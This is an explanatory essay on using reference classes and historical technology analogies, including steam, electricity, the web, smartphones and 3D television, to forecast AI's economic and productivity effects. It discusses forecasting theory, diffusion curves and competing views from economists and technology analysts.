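# Choosing Historical Technology Analogies to Forecast AI's Impact on Society

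## Reference classes, analogies and how technologies spread

Forecasters often predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to an economy by picking an earlier technology that looks similar, such as electricity or the web, and expecting AI to fare in much the same way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people predict from past cases. Economists and sociologists have studied for even longer how new technologies spread. The basic ideas from this research are simple, but people who argue about AI often skip them and go straight to a favourite comparison.

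A forecaster might ask, for example, how much AI will add to yearly growth in US output per hour of work over the next ten years.

A forecaster who takes the comparison between AI and electricity literally would expect small productivity gains in the first ten years and much larger ones a generation later. In Federal Reserve figures, US output per hour grew 1.73 percent a year from 1890 to 1918, when factories were first electrifying, and 2.73 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. According to *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity, AI and military strength, the main gains came late because factories first had to replace their whole system of power distribution with one in which every machine had its own motor. Other things also changed in the 1920s, so electricity doesn't explain the whole one-point increase.

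Comparing AI to the web suggests a faster effect on productivity. Output per hour grew 1.53 percent a year from 1974 to 1995 and 3.15 percent a year from 1996 to 2003, before growth fell back to 1.39 percent. The San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* links the faster growth to the production and use of information technology in general, of which the web was one part. After eight years at the higher rate, output per hour was about 13.5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

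Comparing AI to 3D television leads to a forecast of no measurable effect on productivity. Manufacturers shipped 2.25 million 3D sets in 2010 and over 41 million in 2012, according to Digital Journal's *3D TV is finally officially dead*, but the last two major brands gave up on the format in 2017.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can have. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely heavily on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting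 from the details of the case the "internal approach" and forecasting from the record of similar cases the "external approach". These later became known as the inside view and the outside view.

When people make plans using the inside view, they predictably underestimate time and cost. A building goes up on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike, the weather holds, and many other things go right. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner reasonably ignores it, but ten independent mishaps with a 5 percent chance each create a 40 percent chance that at least one will happen. Kahneman and Tversky named the resulting underestimation the planning fallacy. They noted that it often persists even when people are penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

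Kahneman took the inside view himself in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that the members privately wrote down how long the rest of the work would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other such teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he guessed about two years like everyone else, but he hadn't connected it with his forecast. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and no school ever used the book. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, and argues for using it because it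 generally gives forecasters a rough idea of the right range.

### From a class of cases to a forecast

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred among those cases. Fox's other curriculum teams were a reference class, and their base rate of failure was 40 percent.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned the idea into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then collects the outcomes of those projects, including failures, to find the average and the spread, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to predict the specific events,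 such as a strike or a storm, that will cause a delay.

Placing the new case is the step where the inside view gets back in, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for how much weight it deserves. Suppose a publisher's instinct is that a manuscript will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher's instincts are decent but fallible: given two manuscripts, they pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Guessing at random would score 50 percent, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the figure to run from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect foresight, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance between the average and the instinct:

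4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

With no predictive skill at all, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book, however brilliant it seems.

A forecaster who follows this rule and always pulls estimates toward the average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything on record. This is an obvious objection to the rule, and it matters a great deal for AI. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few true exceptions only by wrongly declaring many ordinary cases exceptional, which is a bad trade in most situations. Their argument is sound for a long run of forecasts, but it is weaker when there is only one forecast to make and the rare outcome would have far larger effects than the others. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes "outside all historical precedents", and that a suitable class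 is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky also presented their correction as a suggestion that nobody had yet tested systematically.

### Every case belongs to many classes

The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran their forecast costs by 44.7 percent on average, and bridges and tunnels by 33.8 percent. An underground railway belongs to both classes. A city that budgets $1 billion for one should expect to pay about $1.45 billion based on the rail average, or about $1.34 billion based on the average for bridges and tunnels.

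Hans Reichenbach observed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that one event falls into many classes and that its probability differs from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this leaves open what to do when two narrow classes overlap, as rail and tunnels do. Theories that define probability as a frequency face this problem, and Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that their main rivals face versions of it. On Hájek's account, a probability is always conditional on some description of the case, so asking for the probability that AI will transform the economy is an incomplete question unless it includes such a description.

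AI is a technology with uses in most industries, a kind of software, a consumer product, and the object of a very large investment boom. The past cases that match each of these descriptions turned out differently.

Cases that are hard to compare on one measure can sometimes be compared on another. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in unrelated fields are hard to compare by cost but easy to compare by the percentage by which they exceeded their budgets, because planning realistically is much the same problem in every field. Similarly, the total value of electricity and that of the smartphone may not be comparable, but we can compare how many years each took to spread from a tenth of households to half.

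### One analogy is a class of one

An analogy here means a comparison with one or a few past cases. It can be very informative about mechanism, as when the history of the factory motors suggests where to look for delays in AI. But it can't supply a base rate, because a single case doesn't show how much outcomes vary or whether its own outcome was typical. For a reference class of construction projects, the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past cases.

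Popular comparisons for AI draw on only a few earlier technologies. In *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Evans (2026) writes that a "platform shift" reshapes technology every 10 to 15 years, and lists four before generative AI: mainframes, personal computers, the web and smartphones. *AI and the Economy* (2026) names five earlier technologies in the class where it places AI: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet.

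A longer list does not by itself solve the problem. The blog post *This time is different* (Eden, 2026) lists twenty heavily promoted products and ideas, including 3D television, NFTs and the metaverse. Eden complains that the people who promoted them now promote AI, but does expect AI to last as one technology among many. Eden chose the twenty because they disappointed, so the failure rate on the list was bound to be close to 100 percent. Evans's list has the opposite bias, since it includes only technologies that reshaped an industry. Neither list can yield a base rate. Estimating one would require defining the class by features that were visible early on, such as a certain level of investment within five years of launch, and then counting what became of every technology in it.

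Economists' favourite reference class for AI, the general-purpose technology, has a milder form of the same problem. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) for a technology that meets three conditions. Many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it, which in turn make it worth improving again. The first condition requires varied uses as well as wide adoption. *Engines of Power* points out that almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together. *AI and the Economy* holds that AI already meets all three conditions, while Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, says only that AI probably belongs in the class. Some caution seems right. Current uses can show that AI is versatile, but decades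 of continued improvement and many further inventions can only be seen afterwards, so putting AI firmly in the class assumes part of what the forecast was meant to find out.

### From invention to diffusion

Comparisons also mislead when they match the date one technology was invented with the date another reached ordinary workplaces. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption happens when one person or organisation decides to start using a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often along with changes to firms, norms and laws. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, a language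 model is the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and people who build simple apps for themselves with AI are the early adopters.

The stages move at different speeds. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, while a hospital takes years to change how it keeps records. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Anyone who compares dates needs to distinguish between these stages, whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI.

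### The S-curve

Diffusion tends to follow an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then level. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

The share is the fraction of possible adopters who have adopted by time t, in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t0 is the year when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. While the share is far below K, it multiplies by exp(r) each year, which means annual growth of about 16 percent if r is 0.15 and about 82 percent if r is 0.6.

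The speed of adoption can be measured by the time the share takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, K. The share reaches 10 percent of K when exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/r years before the midpoint, t0. Because the curve is symmetric, the share reaches 90 percent of K the same number of years after the midpoint. The whole climb therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/r years, or about 4.39/r. That is about 29 years when r = 0.15 and a little over 7 when r = 0.6.

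Forecasters must also decide what counts as an adopter. It can be a person, a household or an organisation, according to TechTarget's summary of the work of Everett Rogers, the sociologist who popularised this way of studying diffusion. If a company counts as an adopter once a single employee uses AI, K for companies may be close to 100 percent even if workers use AI for only a small share of their hours.

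Early data can be used to estimate r fairly well, but they reveal very little about K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, and the curve is almost exactly K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(rt). K and t0 appear only in a product, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give nearly the same numbers as a low ceiling with an earlier one. For example, two technologies with r = 0.6 would have nearly the same early adoption figures if one were on its way to 80 percent of the population with its midpoint in year 10, and the other were going to stop at 20 percent with its midpoint about 2.3 years earlier.

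| Year | Share if the ceiling is 80% | Share if the ceiling is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% |

In year 4 the two differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which an ordinary survey would not detect. The only sign of the ceiling is that growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When adoption is at 5 percent of the ceiling K, the growth rate has dropped only from 0.60 to 0.57, which is less than the year-to-year variation in any real series.

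The curve also can't represent a fall in adoption. Global sales of 3D sets rose from 24 million in 2011 to 41 million in 2012, according to The Conversation's *Third time unlucky for 3D television*, and a logistic curve fitted to the early figures would have predicted that sales would level off somewhere higher. Instead, the format's share of US spending on televisions fell from 23 percent in 2012 to 8 percent in 2016, according to *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*. In the same article, an LG product manager said that, anecdotally, owners had not used the feature much. Sales figures measured adoption but not intensity of use, and data on use might have given an earlier warning.

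With AI, the ceiling may be moving. Evans (2025) observes in *AI Eats the World* that people knew the physical limits of what the next year could bring for personal computers, the web and smartphones, whereas nobody knows how much better language models could get. A model that can do more tasks has more possible users, which raises K. A curve fitted to this year's adoption figures can at best estimate the ceiling for this year's models.

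## The case for comparing AI with steam power and electricity

Economists who compare AI with electricity usually expect AI to matter a great deal, but later than its makers predict. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, and they think the big economic gains from such a technology come decades after it first works, because firms, professions and legal systems are slow to reorganise around it.

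Economists compared computers with electricity before today's AI existed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same remark about electric motors. He defended the parallel at length in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, kinds of organisation, regulations and habits, which David thought typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place.

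Electricity offers more than one precedent. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish the light bulb from the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only while they were spreading. Once everyone had them, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo affected growth for much longer, and it is the precedent that David and his successors have in mind.

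### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical American factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the full length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. More belts ran between storeys through holes in the ceilings, which also let fires spread. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole plant. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructed how electricity replaced this system, using engineers' talks and trade journals.

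Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and factories probably started running machinery on it a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept all the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

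During the 1890s some factory owners split their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. With group drive, an owner could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, or put workshops in separate wings that a long shaft could hardly have reached. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of a product's cost, so total costs fell by less than 1 percent.

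Unit drive replaced the shafts with a separate motor for each machine. This seemed wasteful because it often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive. A motor driving a group of machines needed only enough power for their average load, while each separate motor had to cover its own machine's peak. But a machine with its own motor could stand anywhere, so owners could arrange machines in the order that work passed through them. With the belts gone, cranes could travel overhead, and lamps and skylights could light the whole floor. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those figures came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so the typical factory probably gained less.

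By 1904, most engineers expected that nearly all large tools would come to use unit drive, but it became the usual method only after the First World War. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around the motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many jobs.

In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine compares the spread of motors with the economist John Kendrick's estimates of manufacturing output. The last column below is based on those estimates.

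| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Steam engines' share | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but productivity growth had slowed in every decade leading up to that point. Anyone judging electricity by its effect on output per hour would have been disappointed for more than thirty years.

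### Why the gain waited until the 1920s

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In US manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so an invention in one or two industries can't explain the surge. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more out of their capital.

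David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. Owners lost money if they scrapped a serviceable plant full of shafts, even when a better design existed. Unit drive therefore spread largely through new plants, many of them built in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment. The new plants were often single-storey buildings with lighter walls, since the walls no longer had to support shafting.

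Cheap electricity also came late. According to Devine, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought electricity from utilities for 57 percent of it. David reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

As American factories electrified, labour also became more expensive, for reasons unrelated to electricity. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants had arrived each year. The First World War cut off this immigration, and new laws then kept it from resuming. After 1920, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more in real terms than it had a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright argue that expensive labour and electric power reinforced each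 other. If they are right, a forecaster who expects AI to produce an equally large surge in productivity is assuming that some other change will reinforce AI's effect too.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. National accounts record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but mostly record nothing produced when it spends the same money on retraining staff and redesigning how they work, even though the firm now owns something useful. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured productivity as a general-purpose technology spreads.

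A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to rewriting procedures for a year. Sales fall to $9 million, and official output per worker drops by 10 percent. But if the new procedures are worth the $1 million in lost sales, the firm has still produced $10 million of value. The next year all 100 workers return to making goods, and the new procedures raise output to $10.5 million. Official output per worker rises by almost 17 percent, while the true rise is 5 percent, and part of that is the return on an asset the accounts never recorded. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

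Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, after counting unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software, the level of US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than official measures by the end of 2017.

The J-curve makes the electricity comparison harder to test. It predicts weak productivity figures in AI's early years, but the figures would also be weak if AI were not very useful. To tell which explanation is right, economists would need evidence of the complementary investment itself, such as training budgets and staff time spent on redesign. Even that evidence would be imperfect, because some of the spending is wasted. David warned that firms in a transition pour resources into "blind alleys" that they later abandon, and money spent on procedures that nobody ends up using is a loss even if the accounts record it as an investment.

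### Steam was slower still

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) found that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. In 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture used hardly any.

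Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth partly from the money it saved. A year's use of one steam horsepower cost about £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives a saving of about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The growing stock of engines and the railways added more, but steam's total contribution never reached the 0.68 percentage points a year that information technology added in the United States from 1974 to 1990, when economists were puzzling over why computers had done so little. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), information technology's contribution already looks relatively large before 1995. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published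 version of the steam study, dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

The benefits of steam and electricity both came late, but for different reasons. Steam was slow mainly because early engines were inefficient. To do the same work, an engine from before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth burned 2. For decades, a mill owner with a good river had little reason to switch to steam. The IMF (2025) argues that steam required a reorganisation of its own, moving workers into factories. Devine disagrees, and holds that steam brought nothing like the redesign that came with electric motors. Crafts's evidence supports Devine. The major advances in textile machinery came from inventors who had other sources of power in mind, so factories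 did not have to wait for steam.

If AI resembles early steam, better and cheaper models should bring the gains forward, and models have improved far faster than boilers did. Better models will help much less if AI resembles electricity, because electricity was already good enough to justify reorganising around it, but most firms hadn't done so.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known application of this history to AI. They use the title to describe today's AI as a tool that people can and should control, to predict change over decades, and to argue for policies that make society more resilient rather than drastic measures against superintelligent AI. They present the prediction as the median outcome but don't put probabilities on it. They also count electricity and the internet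 as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have very large effects.

The prediction rests on speed limits at each stage from invention to diffusion, and Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give examples. A model may be capable of a task but fail too often to sell as a product. Some products improve only through use in the real world, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. Organisations, laws and norms then have to adapt, as factories had to when they switched to electricity. Narayanan also recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists, saying AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan sees no particular skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this. The new forecast could prove as wrong as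 Hinton's, but the five years have passed and hospitals still employ radiologists.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis as a claim about causes: a long chain of steps runs from better AI to its effects on society, and many limits along the chain lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Many readers had taken "normal" to mean that little would happen, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it means neither mundane nor predictable. Cars and social media had large effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and AI companions have already surprised most observers. The follow-up also contrasted their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which change comes much faster.

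The guide calls this a very weak claim, and many people who expect fast change could accept most of it, because a chain with many steps might take five years or forty. The guide treats the chain as the core of the thesis and any specific impact as secondary. The part of the original essay that could turn out wrong is its estimate of "decades", which rests on precedents such as the electrified factory.

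Their current position gives more weight to AI's power. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the speed of its effects depends more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. They criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials then delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether trials could run faster. On this view, the length of the delay depends partly on how institutions respond. That seems right, and it weakens any forecast that assumes AI will have the same forty-year delay as electricity.

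### Which countries gain

The 2025 essay draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which applies the same history to competition between nations. Ding argues that a country pulls ahead mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, rather than by inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. It had spread machine tools and standardised parts across far more of its manufacturing, helped by a large supply of trained mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

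Ding's argument depends on some countries diffusing a technology faster than others, so it could hold even if diffusion didn't take decades. If AI took ten years to spread through most economies, a country that managed it in seven could still gain an advantage. The argument's weakness is that there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and many other things separated the winners from the losers.

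### AI arrives over existing wires

Electrification needed power stations, cables, motors and, eventually, new buildings. An office worker can start using a new AI model through a web browser on the day of its release. AI also needs new data centres and a lot of electricity, but AI companies and their suppliers provide these, and customers pay a bill. American factories took more than thirty years to start buying most of their power from outside suppliers.

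Defenders of the comparison reply that reorganising factories took longer than installing wires and motors. By 1919 most factory power was electric, but the productivity gains had not come because most owners had not yet changed how the work was done. When critics objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity ever had, David likewise replied that the pace of the gains depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new machines.

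The factory example doesn't quite prove this, though. The main obstacle that David and Wright identify was physical, since old plants were still worth running, and an accounting firm that adopts AI has no such plants to replace. Factory owners changed their buildings and the organisation of work together, so nobody can tell from this history how long the organisational change would have taken alone.

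Office computers are better evidence for the reply, because they didn't require new buildings. In David's account, companies in the 1980s put personal computers on desks but left the organisation of work much as it was. Many of these machines simply imitated mainframe terminals. By 1990 computers supplied almost 14 percent of the services American businesses got from their equipment, yet from 1988 to 1996 total factor productivity in US business outside farming grew by only 0.11 percent a year. Some of that weakness had other causes, since productivity growth had slowed well before the personal computer existed. Still, computers show that the gains from a technology can come long after businesses buy it, even when they don't have to rebuild their premises.

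The lag before a major effect also shortened with each technology. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers it was about 25 years, counting from the first microprocessors in the early 1970s to the faster growth that began in 1996. These figures depend on the starting date, and steam's lag would be more than 50 years longer if counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine instead of Watt's. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to expect AI to take as long as electricity did.

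David was more careful with the analogy than many who have borrowed it. He found that electric motors spread through factories at 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, measured by their share of factory power, and that computers spread at 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, measured by their share of equipment services. He thought the match was probably a coincidence. He wrote that the history of the electric factory could explain why it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but not whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

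## The case for comparing AI with the web, smartphones and social media

David compared computers with electric motors to explain a delay. Many people in the technology industry make a simpler comparison, treating AI as the next computing platform after the mainframe, the personal computer (PC), the web and the smartphone. A platform here is a technology that other companies build their products on.

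The analyst Benedict Evans is the best-known defender of this view. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, a Lenny's Podcast episode recorded in May 2026, he says AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger. He is responding to people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. In Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn’t What You Think*, he expects companies to spend the next 10 to 15 years building on AI, with effects on jobs and productivity much like those of earlier platforms. After that, he expects people to think of it as ordinary software.

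### New platforms run on old equipment

The software engineer Steve Newman was in his twenties when the web appeared, and its rapid spread startled him. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), he attributes this to what people already had. Offices and many homes had computers, many of them with a modem or network connection for company email or online services such as AOL and CompuServe. The modems used a telephone network that already covered the world. People also wanted services that the web could offer, and most of them needed only new software to use it.

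AI chatbots reached people the same way. ChatGPT is just a website, as Evans notes in *GenAI’s adoption puzzle*, so nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for a telephone company to lay broadband. Newman finds that AI developers could also build on what already existed. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and developers could use such chips to train language models. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and people already did most office work on computers.

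This kind of head start eventually runs out. AI companies have grown quickly by taking over chip production from other uses, and Newman cites a common estimate that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity. Further growth would then have to wait for new factories.

Existing equipment also does little to speed up the later stages of diffusion. Anyone with a PC and a modem could visit an online shop in the late 1990s, but US retail took more than 20 years to move 20 percent of its sales online, according to Evans in *The AI summer*. Retailers had to build new systems and shoppers had to change their habits. Evans said on Lenny's Podcast that large companies typically take about 18 months to buy a piece of software, and guessed that their software overall might look radically different in three to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that change will take decades,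 but they and Evans agree that its speed will depend on organisations.

### Early leaders and unforeseen uses

Netscape, a start-up, dominated the web browser market from 1994. By the late 1990s Microsoft had taken the lead, using its Windows monopoly to distribute its own browser. But the most valuable business on the web turned out to be search, which Google won. *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?* (Battelle, 2025) discusses the investor Fred Wilson's suggestion that OpenAI is now in Netscape's position and Google in Microsoft's, and that both may be missing a more important product than the chatbot. Evans finds that the first company was not the eventual winner in PCs, browsers, search, social networks or smartphones.

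Events in 2026 partly fit the story. Google built a chatbot called AI Mode into its search engine, and within four months more than a billion people were using it. Battelle (2026), in *The Web As Platform*, concludes that Google overtook ChatGPT with a single update. In late October, Google's shares fell by more than 12 percent in a day. Battelle (2026), in *Internet*, attributes the fall to signs that AI answers were weakening Google's traditional search business. Google may have beaten ChatGPT but damaged its own main product in doing so.

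Still, a forecast that early leaders *may* lose is almost impossible to disprove. Newman makes one that is easier to disprove. He expects at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to stay in the lead for the next few years.

Evans also predicts that AI models will become a commodity with low profit margins. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, and this network effect tends to produce one dominant company. Evans sees no such effect in language models and compares their developers with mobile phone operators. Mobile data traffic has grown more than a thousandfold since 2010, but the operators' share prices have barely risen because other companies built the profitable services that run over the networks. If the comparison holds, AI could change the economy a great deal while the companies selling the models earn ordinary returns.

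On the platform view, AI will also have uses that nobody foresees. Evans told Lenny's Podcast that a 1997 list of jobs at risk from the internet would have left out taxi drivers, whose trade Uber later transformed. Airbnb changed hotels much less. Evans therefore considers it "mostly impossible" to score jobs by their exposure to AI. This is a good reason to distrust precise lists of jobs AI will eliminate. It also limits the platform view, because forecasters can't identify which jobs AI will change by comparing it with the web in 1997 either.

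### What computers did for productivity

In 1996, nine years after Solow's remark about computers, growth in US output per hour roughly doubled, from 1.53 to 3.15 percent a year. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited information technology with about two-thirds of the speed-up between the first and second halves of the decade. Computer and chip makers had become far more productive, and as the prices of their products fell, businesses in other industries gave each worker more computing power.

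The McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001) attributed less of the speed-up in productivity growth to computers. It traced nearly all of the speed-up to six industries, including retail, wholesale, chips and computers. Much of the gain in retail came from Walmart, whose large stores and efficient distribution forced competitors to improve. Many other industries spent heavily on computers but gained little.

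The surge was over by about 2004. John Fernald of the San Francisco Fed found in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) that productivity growth slowed mainly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that businesses had already made the largest gains available from computers and the early web.

Smartphones and social media came too late for the surge. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, so both spread while productivity growth was weak. One possible explanation is that official statistics miss the value of free apps. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson found that published estimates of that value fell far short of the trillions of dollars in output lost to the slowdown.

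A forecast that AI will be as big as the internet or mobile phones covers two very different outcomes for productivity. AI could add about 1.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth for eight years if it repeats the record of computers and the early web, but the effect may be too small to see in the national figures if it follows the smartphone instead. The web spread quickly, but businesses had been buying PCs for well over a decade before the surge in productivity growth began.

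### The internet instead of the steam engine

People who compare AI with the internet often care more about other effects than about productivity. The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in the Deccan Herald, objects to executives who liken AI to the steam engine. She argues that steam mainly changed physical work and transport, whereas people use AI to produce ideas and art, and even for therapy and romance. AI has also spread faster than steam did. Like AI, the internet quickly became part of daily life, changed how people communicate, and raised worries about privacy, surveillance, misinformation and the power of a few large companies.

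Olson's most interesting point is that a recent precedent makes a technology's harms harder to forget. Steam's harm to workers is so distant that comparing AI with steam now mostly suggests progress, while people still feel both the good and bad effects of the internet.

Some of her other points are weaker. She says steam took another 150 years after Watt to spread widely through factories and railways, but steam engines already supplied most American factory power 120 years after Watt's patent. She also notes that nobody feared a steam engine would go rogue and destroy civilisation, as some researchers fear AI might. Few people feared that of the internet either, so this point counts against both comparisons. Her case is most useful for identifying which social problems to look for, and it helps little in predicting how soon the economic gains will come.

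### Social media as a model of harm

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (Schneier on Security, 2024), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier use social media as a warning about what companies do with a popular free product. Their argument concerns five features they think AI shares with social media.

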